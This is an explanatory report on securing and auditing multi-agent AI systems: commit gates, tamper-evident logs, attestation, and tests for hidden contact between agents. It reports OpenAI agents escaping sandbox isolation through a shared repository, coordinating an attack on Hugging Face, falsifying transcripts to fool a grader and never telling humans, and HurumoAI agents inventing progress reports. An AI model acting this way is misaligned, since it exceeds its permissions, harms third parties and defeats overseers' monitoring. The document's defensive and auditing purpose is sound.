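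Another kind of gate allows an action only if it would be safe under every explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out. *SafeCommit* (2026) proposes this rule, as does He and Yu's *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), whose gate controls repairs to computer systems. The email about the new account could mean that the supplier changed banks or that someone is impersonating the supplier. Paying is safe only in the first case, so the gate would hold the payment and request the phone call. In an early 40-case trial by He and Yu, strict checking let no unsafe action through, but it also blocked all 19 repairs that the systems needed.

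### What a second source buys

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second source protects better than a second model in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*. A commit gate lets an agent's proposed change take effect, blocks it or refers it to a person. The researchers simulated 2,880 scenarios from 48 kinds of IT task, such as restarting a failed job or changing access rights, often with outdated or incomplete data. In the comparison below, two checks both had to approve a proposal. The first check always used the same small model and a source that shared its data supply with the agent's own source.

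| Second check | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the source lowered the rate by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model lowered it by about 11. The table doesn't show that the different model also reduced the share of tasks completed safely, because it rejected so many good proposals. With an independent source already in place, it cut unsafe actions from 14.7% to 10.1% of all scenarios, but tasks completed safely fell from 45.3% to 27.5%. When every source was out of date, even the last combination approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals.

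Zheng and colleagues also compared costs, assuming 1 unit for rereading the same source, 3 for reading an independent source, 2 for an exact rule check by the system that makes the change, and 10 for asking a person. The "mixed plan" chooses among 37 sequences of checks according to the age of the data, the state of the sources and the checks available.

| Gate | Unsafe actions | Completed safely without a person | Sent to a person | Average cost |
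|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Two models, same source | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0% | 2.00 |
| One model, independent source | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Mixed plan | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 4.96 |
| Exact check, then independent source | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% | 8.82 |

The mixed plan's low rate depends on training with similar faults. On two kinds of fault left out of its training, it allowed 16% and 26% unsafe actions. A separate test on questions about financial tables found no benefit from a second source. One checking model rejected every answer, and the other approved 20% of wrong answers when it had the correct table and 17% when it had a corrupted one. These were small models running on a laptop, and larger ones may do better, but a company should confirm that its checkers can use a second source before paying for one.

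Source-counting can also reduce the number of good payments a gate blocks. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) tested a rule that approved a payment if the approving checkers had read at least two sources. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%, and both had an unsafe rate of 0.1%. At the invoice company, that would be roughly 900 blocked payments a month instead of 7,400. A vote gives weight to rejections, which an attacker may be able to provoke, whereas the two-source rule depends only on approvals. The advantage appeared only where an attacker could persuade some, but not all, of the checkers to block payments, so the company can't assume it would see the same reduction.

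Showing agents better evidence does not replace a gate. When Zheng and colleagues gave agents the independent source and let them reconsider 192 unsafe proposals, about 70% remained unsafe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in 95 failed runs of agent teams. In 72% of them, evidence against the error was present before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude read and labelled the runs for that study, so the 72% and 88% figures depend on its judgement.

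A check can also go out of date before the action it approved. Zheng and colleagues ran a live test in which another program sometimes changed the database between the check and the action. In the 36 cases where this happened, every gate that relied only on models' earlier checks let through the same 12 unsafe actions. A program that checked some of the rules in a separate step before the action let through 16. A gate that checked all the rules in the same database step as the action allowed no unsafe actions in 216 cases and completed 81.0% of tasks. The invoice company could likewise reread the supplier's account at the moment of payment. That would catch a last-minute change but not the forger, whose account is already in the database. The test didn't cover that kind of fraud, because it defined whatever the database contained as true.

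### Rejected arguments stored as facts

Agents can also create apparent sources by saving what they or their checkers write. HurumoAI's agents saved their own fabrications, but even a checker's sound criticism can mislead agents once it is saved. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe a system they built to search for a proof of an unsolved problem in mathematics. Agents proposed proofs, and three models from different developers reviewed any proof presented as complete, which all three had to approve. The system saved the proofs and reviews in a shared library, along with proven statements that another agent extracted from both.

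In 10 of the 12 rounds of review, the Claude reviewer returned an error or an unreadable answer. The program recorded these failures as rejections, which made approval impossible, and didn't alert anyone. By contrast, the Gemini reviewer approved three supposed solutions that the GPT reviewer rejected. No proof got unanimous approval, so every review in the system was a criticism of a rejected proof.

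Of the 93 extracted statements that entered the library, 24 came from these reviews, stripped of their context. In one case, a reviewer had worked out that a proof's own equation gave 4/9, not the 5/8 it claimed. The library kept this as an established result, without indicating that it was part of a refutation. Of the library's 1,469 answers to later agents, 174 cited at least one of the 24 statements. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this led to worse proofs. The other 69 statements also came from proofs that nobody had approved.

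The same could happen with invoices. Suppose a checker rejects a payment and writes, "If the new account were genuine, this invoice would match the order." If the memory keeps only the second half of that sentence, it will contain a reason to pay. The company should save each note with its source, its purpose and the outcome of the case, and record crashed checks as crashes. If a checker later cites the note, the gate shouldn't count it as a new source, because it came from the same invoice.

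### False labels and unseen origins

A gate that counts sources relies on labels that show where each piece of evidence came from, and those labels can be false. A forger who learns that the company requires two sources has good reason to invent a second. Digital signatures can prove which system sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but as He and Yu point out, a badly configured sensor will also validly sign a wrong reading. Likewise, the clerk in the invoice example used their own valid login to enter the forger's account.

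Two sources can also share an origin that nobody recorded. If the reviewer takes the supplier's phone number from the supplier record, and the forger's email also changed that number, the call will reach the forger. Two credit agencies may buy their data from the same registry. Records of origin can show that two reports have a common source, but Bara notes that they can't prove that no common source exists.

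Pandey and colleagues recommend treating all evidence of unknown origin as if it came from one unknown party. A missing origin label can then delay a payment but can't make a false one more likely to be approved. The rule doesn't catch incorrect labels. Someone has to check those outside the system, for example by asking the bank whether it sent the confirmation.

An auditor also has to check whether the gate counted correctly, and the agents' conversation may not show this. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) explains that the public transcript can be the same whether the gate counted two copies as independent or identified them as copies. A complete log of what the gate admitted, and under which origin, would settle the question, but the auditor can't know the log is complete if the company can delete entries from it.

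## Securing records that agents and operators cannot rewrite

Suppose Checker-037 approves a payment without opening the delivery record. The next morning, an administrator hides this by adding a false log entry that shows the checker opening the record. An auditor who reads the log will find nothing wrong. Before relying on any record, the auditor therefore has to find out who could have changed it without leaving a trace.

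### Four levels of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence by who could still falsify it undetected, and this rank is one of three parts of the grade they give an audit.

| Evidence | Example at the invoice company | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Checker-037 writes that it compared the invoice with the delivery record | The agent, and anyone who can edit its text |
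| Logs held by the operator or provider | The payment system's database, or the model developer's record of requests | The company's administrators, or the developer |
| Signed records in a tamper-evident log whose state outsiders witness | The same entries, with a fingerprint of the whole log sent to the auditor every hour | Whoever writes the entries, by writing a false one in the first place |
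| Records produced under attestation | A program in a protected part of a chip writes and signs the entries | Someone who breaks the chip's protection or controls the manufacturer's keys |

HurumoAI's invented progress reports were the weakest kind of evidence. Most companies probably have evidence one level stronger. Figuera (2026) writes in *Notarized Agents* that every commercial monitoring product for agents collects its records from the agent's software or the operator's systems. Agents without write access to such a log can't change it, but an administrator can. A second log kept by the model developer helps a little, because the administrator can't change it without the developer's cooperation. But it covers only what the model received and returned, not what the payment system did next.

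### How a Merkle tree exposes a changed record

Tamper-evident logs depend on hashes, the fingerprints that Zhu and Wang use to detect modified agents. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a record of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second record with the same number.

Take four records of one payment:

1. The processing agent opens the invoice.
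2. The processing agent proposes a payment of $4,200.
3. Checker-037 opens the delivery record.
4. Checker-037 accepts the payment.

A program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one number, the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree:

```
                root = H(h12, h34)
               /                  \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /         \            /         \
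      h1           h2        h3           h4
```

The company sends the root to the auditor at 6 p.m. Weeks later, the auditor asks for proof that Checker-037 opened the delivery record. The company hands over record 3 and its inclusion proof, the hashes h4 and h12. The auditor hashes record 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12 to get a root. If this root equals the one from 6 p.m., record 3 was in the log by then and nobody has changed it since. The auditor can check this without seeing the other three records. An entry that an administrator added the next morning would fail this test.

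Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 80 million events needs a proof of about 3 kilobytes, according to a result cited in *Right to History* (2026).

Many logs also put the hash of each record into the next one, which fixes the order of the records. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this chain with and without Merkle trees by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed tampering with the last event because no later record contained that event's hash. Adding Merkle trees exposed the tampering at all ten positions.

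Neither method exposes a company that keeps two complete logs and shows one to its auditor and the other to its bank, because each log passes every test on its own. The standard for Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging website certificates, describes this danger but leaves open how users should compare what they have seen. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a later solution, in which several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. The system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) links its batches of records but has no public witness, so this deception remains possible.

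Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a public blockchain, so two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed on a witness beforehand. They estimate that publishing a root for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on an inexpensive network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The invoice company could instead send the root to its auditor and its bank every hour. An administrator can still rewrite the latest entries until the next root goes out, so a shorter interval gives better protection.

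The company has to start signing its log before anything goes wrong, because a signature added today to last year's log shows only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed. If someone takes over the computer that writes the log, every entry from then on may be false, even if its hashes and signatures are valid.

### Receipts from the other side

One way to limit false entries is to get the record from whoever receives an agent's request, as Figuera proposes in a protocol called Sello. When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, for example, the bank writes a receipt with the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its key, and publishes it in a witnessed log. The owner can then find the receipt without help from the agent or the firm that runs it.

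At the invoice company, the owner and the operator are the same, so the receipts should also go to someone outside management, such as the auditor. A bank statement is already a simple receipt of this kind.

Figuera acknowledges that Sello has limits. An agent that never contacts a participating service leaves no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. Services also have little reason to issue receipts today. The company owns the delivery system, so a receipt from the carrier that delivered the goods would be better evidence than one from the company's database.

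### What attestation proves

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code and configuration. The program creates a signing key inside the protected area, and the hardware signs a report containing the hash and the public half of that key. The report's signature depends on a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. An auditor who checks the report knows which program holds the signing key, so an administrator can't forge the program's records.

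Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that trusted hardware is fast, but its users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Attackers have also learnt secrets from such areas indirectly, for example by measuring timing or memory use.

Even perfect attestation proves only which code ran. If the checkers' published instructions are to accept any invoice under $10,000, the hardware will confirm that they ran with exactly those instructions. It will also confirm that the correct program was running when hidden text in an invoice hijacked it, because the attack changes the program's input, not its code. Attestation is still useful because the auditor can test the same program on faulty invoices and know that the results apply to the version in use.

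The report also has to cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of them not loaded, without any warning. Attesting the package would not have revealed this, so the company has to record which rules were active while the agent ran.

### The auditor's checks in order

For each record that matters to the conclusion, Ghanem and Al-Bander's procedure comes down to six checks:

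1. Compare the hash in the attestation report with the published hash of the agent's code and configuration. Someone must also have read that code, since a match with a bad program is worth little.
2. Confirm that the report covers the key that signed the records.
3. Verify the record's signature.
4. Verify its inclusion proof against a root that the witnesses hold.
5. Verify the consistency proofs between successive roots. These show that each later log contains the earlier one unchanged, with new entries only at the end.
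6. Repeat the work that the record describes, using an ordinary program or another developer's model, and report any difference.

A record that passes all but the attestation checks belongs to the third level, and an unsigned provider log belongs to the second. A conclusion takes the level of the weakest record it depends on. If the auditor has attested records of every payment but only an ordinary database of changes to suppliers' bank details, an administrator could still hide the forged account by editing that database.

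### Proving which model produced an output

The invoice company can attest its own programs, but its agents' model may run on the developer's servers. The developer could save money by quietly substituting a smaller or more heavily compressed model. Verifiable inference is meant to rule this out. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It then supplies with each answer a mathematical proof that the model with this fingerprint produced the answer from the customer's input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer can check it without seeing the weights.

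Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues give four reasons. The proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and the prover has to fingerprint all this data. For larger models or longer inputs, the data may not fit in the processor's memory and has to be repeatedly moved in and out. The prover also needs exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, which AI chips weren't designed for. *DiFR* (2025) calls such proofs impractical for production. The table includes newer results, but the tests used different hardware and security settings, so only large differences between results are meaningful.

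| System | Parameters in the model | Reported time to produce a proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for a pass over 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | 124 million | 174 tokens per minute | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | Xia and colleagues |

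*DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with zkLLM would take about 18 days, which assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token. Spread over the 2,048 tokens processed in one pass, the same 803 seconds come to 0.39 seconds per token. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof for each layer of the network, so that several machines can share the work.

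Even on the more favourable reading, the invoice company would need about 62 graphics processors running day and night, for a model much smaller than a frontier one. This assumes that a processing agent and a checker each handle an invoice in one pass of about 2,000 tokens, which would require 200,000 proofs a month at 803 seconds each. The Attestable figure would greatly reduce that number, since it implies proofs about 20 times faster per token on a larger model. But it comes from the vendor's own blog post and is too uncertain to plan around until someone else has reproduced it.

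*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that provides less certainty. The provider commits to the model's internal values in a Merkle tree and later reveals those along a path through the network. Committing to all the values takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, while zkLLM needs 388.3 seconds to prove the same calculation. The faster method assumes that a substituted model's internal values would look different, which cryptography doesn't guarantee. At about 1.7 megabytes each, 200,000 proofs a month would take up 340 gigabytes.

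Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that verifiable inference for the largest models is not ready for production. For now, the invoice company has to rely on the developer's word, or on attestation from the developer's hardware, for which model ran. Like attestation, a proof would not show that the answer is correct, because the right model can still produce a wrong one.

### A perfect record of part of the work

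All these methods protect existing records, but they don't show whether the records cover everything that happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an example that Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company, found in its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because its program might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the program had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its maximum, and the other eight were compressed pages cut off at the same limit. Signing, witnessing and attesting these readings would not have shown whether they were complete, because a hash of part of a page is valid for that part. A reader could still have mistaken a partial page for a whole one.

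Certisyn also found 298 pages whose hashes changed between readings. Of these, 294 had kept the same length, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed almost every change. These figures describe one program reading web pages, so they don't show how often agents' logs are incomplete. But an agent that reads only the first 30 pages of a 40-page contract would produce the same kind of misleading record.

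Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask for a statement of scope with three fields, an idea they take from Certisyn. The invoice company's statement for one month might read:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Did the observation finish? | Yes, except for 310 requests during an outage on the 12th |
| Which population does it cover? | Every request that agents sent through the payment gateway |
| What does it exclude, and why? | The 310 requests, because the recorder was down, and payments that staff made on the bank's website, because these bypass the gateway |

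If a record has no such statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part it observed. Better signatures don't change this, so scope is separate from the four levels.

The company writes the statement itself, so the auditor has to check it against a source outside the log. Suppose the bank lists 98,700 payments to suppliers, but the company can account for only 98,640 from its log and its list of payments made by staff. Someone or something made the other 60 payments without leaving a record, and no inclusion proof could have revealed them.

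Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not guarantee a complete record. If an agent bypasses the gateway, the recorder never receives the event. They suggest attesting the gateway so outsiders can confirm it runs the published code. The company should also make the gateway the only program with the bank credentials.

### "Auditable Agents" and its scan of six projects

An auditor also needs the right details about each event. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list five requirements: what the agent did, in what context, whether the action complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They prove that a rule becomes impossible to check if the log omits even one field the rule depends on. If the invoice company doesn't record who approved each payment, an auditor can't tell from its other records whether an agent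 approved its own request.

Nian and colleagues used their own program to scan the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and Generative Agents, to see how well existing software meets such requirements. The program reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. Someone who can steer the model might use such a tool to run commands and, if the log is accessible, to change it.

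The scan shows that these projects may have weak foundations for trustworthy records, but it doesn't measure auditability, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. A project with no findings might keep no log at all. They examined code rather than records of actual runs, so the number of findings doesn't show what share of actions each project logs or whether an auditor could reconstruct them.

The 617 findings are not all confirmed faults, and only 134 were in the program's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of the program produced 680 raw findings and classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the rate may not apply to the other six projects. Still, a person should review the 617 findings before anyone calls them vulnerabilities.

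They have more direct evidence that better logging is practical, though it also comes from their own software. A program that intercepted each tool call, checked it against the rules and wrote a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the agent that made a call but not the full chain of agents that passed the request along. The invoice company needs that chain because its test for separate duties has to trace everyone who asked for a payment.

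Reconstructing the chain afterwards works poorly. Nian and colleagues also tested hidden statistical signals that are inserted as agents write and can later reveal which agent wrote which passage. After they removed all the agents' names, the method was only 21.5% to 24.5% accurate, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives.

### What to record as the population grows

With one agent, a list of tool calls may be enough. With 600, an auditor also has to know how the agents affected one another. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action: the proposed action, the rule check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. The invoice company should add three kinds of event to these:

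| Event | Details to record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Message between agents | Sender, recipient, full text and the task it belongs to | Who first asked for a payment, and whether anyone told the checker what to decide |
| Change to memory | Old and new text, author and source | Where a false "fact" came from and which agents read it |
| Creation, replacement or restoration of an agent | Parent, version, instructions and remaining authority | Which version acted, and whether copying increased its authority |

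The scan of OpenClaw shows why changes to memory matter. One add-on contained instructions for the assistant to edit a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. A log of tool calls alone might show that the assistant wrote to the file, but not how the edit would affect that behaviour.

Messages between agents are the hardest to record, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Uravation's 62 agents form 1,891 pairs, and the invoice company's 600 form 179,700. Most pairs have no need to exchange messages, so the company can permit only the necessary channels and log those completely. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder misses communication outside the tool calls it intercepts.

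### Storage and privacy

Protecting the records takes little time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, mostly with artificial workloads on one computer, each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. If the invoice company logs 40 events per invoice, its 4 million events a month will need about 2 gigabytes. At the same rate, Anthropic's billion monitored decisions in August would need about 512 gigabytes.

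Storing the full text costs more, because an agent may receive its instructions, the invoice and the whole conversation so far at every step. If this averages 50 kilobytes per event, the invoice company will add about 200 gigabytes a month. That is still affordable, but someone has to store it securely for as long as an auditor might need it.

A log that nobody can change seems to conflict with privacy, because the records contain suppliers' bank details and employees' messages, and people may have a legal right to have their data erased. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the permanent log. They store the contents separately and encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only the keys to those three. To erase an event, the company destroys the key material and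 leaves the hash in place.

Destroying only an event's key, however, does not make the event permanently unreadable, because that key can be derived again from the key for its whole batch. A court that obtains the batch key can read the entire batch. Whether destroying keys counts as erasure under European data protection law depends on the circumstances, including what can be learned from the remaining details.

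Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log, partly for privacy and partly because some developers may forbid customers to record it. An auditor looking for a hidden motive would probably want to read it. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest limiting tamper-evident logging to the records that the audit's conclusions depend on. At the invoice company, these would include approvals, changes to bank details and messages to checkers, but not every draft an agent wrote. The company would have to list the drafts as excluded in its scope statement, so that nobody later takes their absence as evidence that they contained nothing suspicious.

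## Testing whether separated agents are communicating

A log of permitted channels can't show contact through a channel that nobody knew about. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found such a channel during a test that each was supposed to take alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did, and OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

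### What the agents had in common

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each in its own sandbox, and intended to isolate them from one another. But the agents installed software packages from the same internal repository, which wasn't built to hide users' activity from each other. The agents could create folders there and see each other's folders, so they wrote messages as folder names.

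Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had the same problem too, because their tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass and found others doing the same on the board.

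### Ten weeks from first contact to discovery

The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the repository asking for a missing file |
| 13 May | Other agents begin to find such notes and add their own |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | Staff investigating a security alert find the board again, and the on-call team advises that the test can continue |
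| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI replaces the repository |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

OpenAI's staff saw the board twice in those 69 days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. When OpenAI dealt with the outage in early July, its incident-response leaders still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. The invoice company should therefore decide in advance to stop the work if separated agents make contact, and decide who must be told. OpenAI is now writing rules of this kind.

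Replacing the repository erased the messages, but agents were exchanging new ones about a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks the first board existed, and its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised contact. On the board that became the main one, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, so a weekly check for contact would have been far too late.

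### How the agents delegated work

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for help. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget joined, and the founder sent it a file of notes. This successor then gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed work on, and nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

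Some agents were assigned to recruit others. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin their own task. The result was less orderly than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

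OpenAI hadn't appointed an orchestrator for this group. An auditor who used an inventory like the invoice company's to trace who controlled each agent would have found no link between these agents, because the "takes instructions from" entry would have been wrong for hundreds of them. An auditor therefore can't confirm that duties are separate without also checking for hidden contact.

### Altered transcripts

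Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of them, or about 7%. Each of these shows at least one command or result that differs from what happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The agents wanted to deceive an automated grader that they expected to read the transcripts, although OpenAI wasn't using one. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

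OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This appears to conflict with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different logs from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs. Until someone resolves this, an auditor should assume that an agent able to break out of its sandbox can also falsify its own transcript.

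The investigators found no successful attempt to change older entries. They can't rule one out, partly because agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

### No agent warned a human

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. But across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and no agent did.

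Some of these agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead. The incident therefore doesn't show what agents would do if they had a clear way to report. The invoice company could test this by giving every agent a tool for contacting the head of internal audit, sending a few agents a forbidden message, and counting how many report it. It would still need the other tests even if the result was good, because an agent that has joined in forbidden communication has less reason to report it than one that has just received a strange message.

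### Why checking pairs is not enough

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the invoice company grew from 600 agents to 6,000, the number of pairs would increase about a hundredfold, from 179,700 to 17,997,000. At one second per pair, checking them all would take 208 days.

The company could test only the pairs it most needs to keep apart. Its 500 processing agents and 80 checkers form 40,000 such pairs. But a processing agent can also send a message to a checker through a third agent, such as an orchestrator, and a search of direct contacts would miss it.

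Shared resources are easier to count than pairs of agents. OpenAI's main message board alone connected about 1,200 agents, or 719,400 pairs, and anyone watching that part of the repository could have seen all the board's traffic. If the invoice company has 600 agents and 40 shared resources, it has to establish what each agent can do with each resource, which makes 24,000 entries. With 6,000 agents, it would have 240,000 entries, only ten times as many.

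### Mapping every shared resource

The company can start by listing everything that one agent can change and another can observe. The list should include job queues, error logs, caches, calendars and software repositories as well as databases and shared folders. The tester draws an arrow from each agent to every resource it can change, and from every resource to each agent that can observe it. If a path of arrows leads from a processing agent to a checker, a message could travel along it. A simple program can find all such paths, including those that pass through other agents.

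Documentation is a poor basis for this map. OpenAI's repository was meant to deliver software, but permission to install packages was enough to leave messages in it. The tester should therefore give a program a processing agent's credentials and have it try to leave a random word in every system it can reach. A second program with a checker's credentials then looks for the word.

This test misses any channel that neither program tries. In July, agents also exchanged files through outside services, which would not appear on a map of internal systems. Agents could signal through timing too. Suppose the company lets processing agents send checkers only fixed fields, but an agent can choose whether to submit a proposal in an odd or an even second. Each of its 200 monthly invoices could then carry one bit, and 20 bits are enough to identify one of a million suppliers. The company can close this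 channel by releasing proposals in batches and in random order.

Some paths have to stay open because the work depends on them. For example, a checker has to receive the proposed payment to check it. The map shows only where contact is possible, so the company needs other tests to find out whether it happens.

### Planting markers

A marker is a unique piece of information that the tester puts into one agent's data and then looks for everywhere else. For example, the tester could add a random 20-digit number to a processing agent's private memory and search for it in the checkers' inputs, memory and output, and in every shared resource. False alarms are very rare because the same number is unlikely to appear by chance. But the tester must put the number somewhere only that agent can read, because a number on the invoice, for example, would reach the checker legitimately.

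A plain text search finds the number only if the agent passes it on unchanged. Of roughly 1.2 million entries on OpenAI's main board, 1,048,169 were fragments of files, most of them compressed. A text search would have missed a marker inside one of those files. Wijk and colleagues could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified, leaving about a quarter unreadable.

An agent may also have no reason to pass on a random number. The July agents mostly shared what would help with their tasks, so a marker that the agents need for a task may work better. The tester gives two agents the same invoice, which neither can process without a six-digit release code, and gives the code to only one of them. If the other agent enters the correct code, it almost certainly didn't guess it, since a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The test works even if the agents disguise the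 code when they pass it on. The tester should limit the number of attempts and block any resulting payment. Impossible tasks drove OpenAI's agents to look for ways around their restrictions, so the tester should run this test in a closely watched copy of the system.

If the tester plants 300 markers and none turns up elsewhere, the true share of leaked markers could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the search recognises every leak. If the search finds only 60% of the messages that the tester has hidden in shared resources, the limit rises to about 1.7%. Neither figure covers information that agents would find more useful than the markers.

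### Comparing the agents with isolated copies

Contact can also show up as agreement. If two checkers are secretly comparing notes, their decisions may match more often than they otherwise would. However, checkers that run on the same model agree a lot anyway, so the tester needs a baseline. One way to get it is to run two copies with the same instructions on machines that share nothing, and to give them the same invoices:

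*excess agreement = agreement in normal operation − agreement between isolated copies*

Suppose the isolated copies make the same decision on 82% of 500 difficult invoices. If two checkers in normal operation agree on 83%, the tester has no evidence of communication, because a difference of up to about five percentage points could be chance. Agreement on 95% would need an explanation, though it might be an innocent one, such as a new instruction that both checkers received and the isolated copies didn't.

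This test is bad at finding rare contact. If two agents collude on one invoice in 10,000, a sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including it. It can also miss agents that cooperate without becoming more alike, as OpenAI's agents did when they divided up the work. The baseline is useless if the supposedly isolated copies were in contact. Anyone who had used the July test runs as a baseline would have included the contact in it and found no excess agreement.

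### Reading activations and written reasoning

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These may reveal that an agent is coordinating with another even if its messages look harmless. A researcher records activations from agents known to be colluding and from agents doing similar work honestly, and then trains a simple classifier called a probe to distinguish them. For a list of activations *h*, the probe computes

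*score = w·h + b*

where the training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The researcher raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more collusion but also produces more false alarms.

A probe may miss kinds of collusion that weren't in its training examples. It may also react to cooperation in general, which would make it useless for agents whose job is to cooperate. The invoice company can use one only if the model's developer provides the activations or runs the probe itself. The July incident provides no evidence about how well probes work. Wijk and colleagues couldn't even question the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

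They could read the agents' written reasoning, which was often explicit. One agent called the repository a "covert mailbox among agents". OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for and gives no false-alarm rate. Reasoning is less useful if an agent doesn't write down what it is doing, or if each transcript contains only a harmless part of the plan. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* raises the second problem and expects it to get worse as staff rely on AI summaries of many agents' work.

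### How well the July searches worked

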